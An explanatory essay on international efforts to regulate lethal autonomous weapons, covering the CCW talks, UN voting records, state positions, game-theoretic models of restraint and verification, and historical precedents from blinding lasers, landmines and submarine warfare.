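The conference gave the government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, states will wait until the drafting is finished to decide whether it is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. So they have not banned anything or promised to negotiate a treaty, and any of the 128 parties can still block the instrument's wording, legal status or adoption.

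Switzerland, which presided over the talks, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The Associated Press called it a softened agreement to extend discussions, in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss view has some merit, because the experts were previously asked to write elements of an instrument and are now asked to write the instrument itself. But the states that disliked the earlier text can still block the next one.

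Even if the talks succeed, the rules will take effect slowly. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers took about 33 months from adoption to entry into force. If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2028 and accepted it at the same pace, it would enter into force around September 2031.

### The votes in New York

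No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, whose First Committee deals with disarmament. Since 2023 the committee has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full Assembly confirmed the first two resolutions with 152 and 166 votes in favour, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed with 164.

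Support has hardly changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. In 2024 states arranged talks in New York that were open to every country, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. A year later they asked the CCW to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The October 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", and 163 states still voted for it.

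These resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one and keep developing the weapons. Fewer states have asked for a binding rule. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count during the November conference. Jurist describes the 98 as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one.

### Who wants what

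The United States prefers voluntary norms. It voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, but in October 2026 it was one of five states to vote against, with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. It also voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but against it in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes its stated fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. This objection is to international control in general, so better-drafted weapons rules would probably not overcome it.

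Russia has opposed the resolutions on autonomous weapons more consistently. It maintains that humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its head of delegation in Geneva reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

China's position is less clear. It abstained in the 2023 and 2024 votes, but it has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. However, it describes these weapons as indiscriminate, impossible to stop once started, and able to learn beyond what their makers expected. A drone with an off switch would not fit that description, so China could join such a ban and still build most of the weapons that worry campaigners.

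European states are divided. Austria put forward the General Assembly resolutions, the Netherlands chaired the expert group, and France and Germany have favoured banning weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the rest. Countries closer to Russia have been warier. Human Rights Watch recorded that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained in 2024. None of them had abstained or voted against in the full Assembly a year earlier. Fifteen states abstained in 2024 and seven in December 2025, so at least eight of the 15 had stopped abstaining.

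Ukraine also abstained in 2024. It is fighting a larger army that jams its drones, so a rule requiring a working link to an operator would hamper its military more than Austria's. Most of the seven states that proposed the one-year timetable face no comparable threat. That makes the limits easier for them to accept, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

### Voluntary promises

In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The endorsing states say they will review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators to guard against automation bias, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapons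 and has no inspectors. Its content resembles the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, so it required little change from the United States.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague the same year. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a text with 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not sign. Their refusal is a poor sign for a treaty, because the text was not binding and signing it would have created little legal obligation. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma".

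### The prisoner's dilemma

He was referring to a standard problem in game theory. Two states each choose whether to hold back or deploy autonomous weapons. In the table, 4 is the best outcome for a state and 1 is the worst, and the first number in each pair is state A's outcome.

| | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by deploying whether B restrains itself (4 instead of 3) or deploys (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both deploy and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves. A promise doesn't change this, because each state gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

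Verification can change the result. Suppose A deploys in secret, and B has a probability *p* of finding out in time to deploy as well. If the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, cheating gives A an average of

4 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 4 − 2*p*

If *p* is greater than one half, this is less than the 3 that A gets from restraint. Inspectors only need to catch enough violations to make cheating worse on average than restraint.

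Reciprocity can work without inspectors if the two states expect to face each other for years. Suppose each restrains itself until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then deploys for good. A cheater gains one point a year until its rival finds out, and loses one point in every year after that. Let δ be the value a state places on next year compared with this year, and *k* the number of years before discovery. Restraint pays if

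δ^*k* ≥ ½

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, a state does not gain by cheating as long as its rival would discover it within six years, but if δ is 0.7, that limit falls to one year. A government that expects war soon will care much less about its reputation years from now, so agreements of this kind are weakest when states are closest to fighting.

False alarms are also dangerous when each side's restraint depends on the other's. To the soldiers under attack, a drone that locks onto a target its pilot chose and then loses its radio link looks like one that chose the target itself. If their side treats this as cheating, both sides may end up deploying autonomous weapons although neither intended to.

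The payoffs are open to question. Suppose autonomous weapons are so unreliable that deploying them alone is worth only 2.5, because they sometimes hit their owner's troops. A then does best to show restraint if B does, so A only needs to be confident that B will. The payoffs may also differ by weapon. Two navies might agree not to let munitions search shipping lanes but refuse any limit on the guns that shoot down missiles.

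Rivals have sometimes agreed to limits when neither saw much to gain from cheating. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But a year later the United States voted against a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which passed by 115 votes to eight with 44 abstentions, according to Klare.

### Checking software

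During the Cold War, American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may be physically identical to one that doesn't. An engineer can turn the first into the second by changing a line of code, and an inspector who had already examined the drone would not know about the change. Armies are also unlikely to show an enemy their targeting code, because the enemy could use it to design disguises.

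Some hardware shows more clearly whether a person could intervene in an attack. The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia, for example, lacked antennas. A treaty could require every armed drone to carry a communications link, and investigators could check wreckage for one. But an antenna shows only that a person could have intervened, not that anyone had to approve the attack.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep records, including the sensor data and the operator's command, to show that a person had ordered each attack. A computer would reduce each record to a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The army would deposit the hash with an international body but could keep the record itself secret. If somebody later questioned an attack, the army would hand over only the record of that attack, and inspectors would recalculate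 its hash to check that nobody had altered it.

Such a system would need few inspections. If 5% of an army's attacks lacked a genuine record, a random sample of 60 attacks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Getting a complete list of attacks to sample from would be difficult, since an army would leave off any attack it wanted to hide. Inspectors would have to compile their own list from satellite images, wreckage and witnesses, which is hard in a war with thousands of drone strikes a day.

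A genuine record also shows little about how good the decision was, because it would look the same if a soldier had simply approved every target the software proposed.

Horowitz and Scharre have suggested a more modest measure, an agreement on autonomous incidents modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to avoid collisions at sea. States could explain how their uncrewed vehicles behave and consult each other when a vehicle does something alarming. This could prevent some of the false alarms that are so damaging when each state keeps to limits only if others do, though it would not reveal secret deployment. The ICRC's proposed limits on where and for how long a weapon may search would also be easier to check from outside than the conditions under which its software would trigger an attack.

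### Three earlier rules

States have often accepted limits on weapons without any inspections, and have kept some of them much better than others.

In 1995, the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning the use or transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. That October, the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could have blinded people. Russia later joined the protocol, as did China, which had offered a portable blinding laser for sale in 1995. No army is known to have made such weapons a regular part of its arsenal since. The protocol has no inspectors, but it still lets armies use lasers that dazzle people temporarily or damage sensors. In the table's terms, being the only side to use blinding lasers was not worth much more than mutual restraint.

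Landmines were more useful, and in 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only to restrict them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and 122 countries signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries that produce landmines has fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen.

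In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared a Russian invasion. The treaty allows members to leave with six months' notice, but a member at war when the six months end stays bound until the fighting stops. Ukraine therefore declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for. Support elsewhere has held up. That December, 159 states voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution on the treaty, one voted against and 19 abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Four of the five departing states had abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons.

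The 1936 London Protocol on submarine warfare fared worst. It barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Almost every naval power, including Germany, accepted it. On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. Its captain said he had mistaken the ship for an armed merchant cruiser. Germany dropped the remaining limits over the following year. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the British and Americans had fought in a similar way.

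The submarine rule failed even though it was clear and most violations were obvious. Submarines depend on staying hidden, but to follow the rule they had to surface near a ship that might be armed and would certainly radio for help. They also had no room for the people they were supposed to rescue.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main powers joined | Yes | No | Yes |
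| Military value of what they gave up | Low | High for a state with a long, threatened border | Very high |
| Ease of spotting a violation | Moderate, from injuries | High, once someone finds the mine | High |
| What states did | Kept the rule | Mostly kept it, until some felt threatened | Abandoned it in war |
| Closest parallel | A ban on a design that armies can do without | A ban on weapons triggered by people | A rule that a jammed drone must wait for a person |

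The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can prohibit a weapon because of what its makers designed it to do, and a ban on autonomous weapons with target profiles that represent people would work similarly. However, states are losing the chance to act before armies depend on autonomous weapons, as Russia and Ukraine test drones that choose their own targets. Landmines are the closest match in how they work, but a mine in the ground is physical evidence, while software can be deleted.

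The submarine rules best illustrate how jamming could undermine limits on autonomous drones. A drone that must wait for a person when its link fails loses the advantage the army bought it for, much as a submarine did when it surfaced. States at war would probably abandon such a rule quickly if it applied everywhere. They might keep a narrower one, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people in towns, because they could still use the same drones against tanks and radars in open country. Even the narrower rule could be hard to keep, since infantry defending a town may want the drones most.

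### A treaty without the main military powers

If the talks fail in 2028, the states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as Canada did over landmines. They could hold their own conference, or the General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Løvold, whose newsletter favours binding rules, thinks they will now have to look outside the CCW. They would probably get a stronger text, but the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons would probably not sign it.

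American conduct on landmines offers some hope for such a treaty. The United States never joined the ban, but since the 1991 Gulf War it is known to have used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. The treaty explains only part of this restraint, because the United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, and precise bombs gave it other ways to protect its troops. In 2024 it sent mines to Ukraine, which was then still a full member. Russia, also outside the treaty, has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. States outside a treaty seem to follow its norm when they have alternatives and domestic critics, and to ignore it when they are fighting a major war and want the weapon.

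A treaty could also influence countries that haven't joined it, through their allies. The landmine treaty forbids members from helping anyone do what it prohibits, so an American commander working with troops from a member state had to plan around those troops' obligations. A similar clause on autonomous weapons could stop a member from hosting another country's drones or supplying them with targets. It might also cut off parts made in member states, although the Jetson modules in Russian drones show how easily small electronics get past a ban.

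How much a treaty would achieve depends on which states carry out the attacks. Suppose armies would carry out 1,000 autonomous attacks on people a year, 100 of them by states willing to join the treaty. Perfect compliance by members would prevent those 100. If the stigma also led outsiders to forgo a tenth of their attacks, it would prevent another 90. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a treaty obeyed only by its keenest supporters would achieve little, and why even a weak effect on outsiders could nearly double the number of attacks prevented.

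The benefit could grow as the weapons spread. Drones are cheap, and dozens of states that cannot afford a modern air force could buy autonomous drones within a few years. Many of these states voted for the October resolution. A government that has not yet bought such weapons can join a ban without retraining troops, scrapping stocks or costing its manufacturers orders. The treaty would then keep these countries from acquiring the weapons, though it would do little in the meantime for people within range of Russian or Ukrainian drones. The Baltic withdrawals suggest that some members would leave if a heavily armed neighbour threatened them. If the treaty copied the landmine ban's exit clause, they would have to give months of notice and could not lawfully leave during a war.
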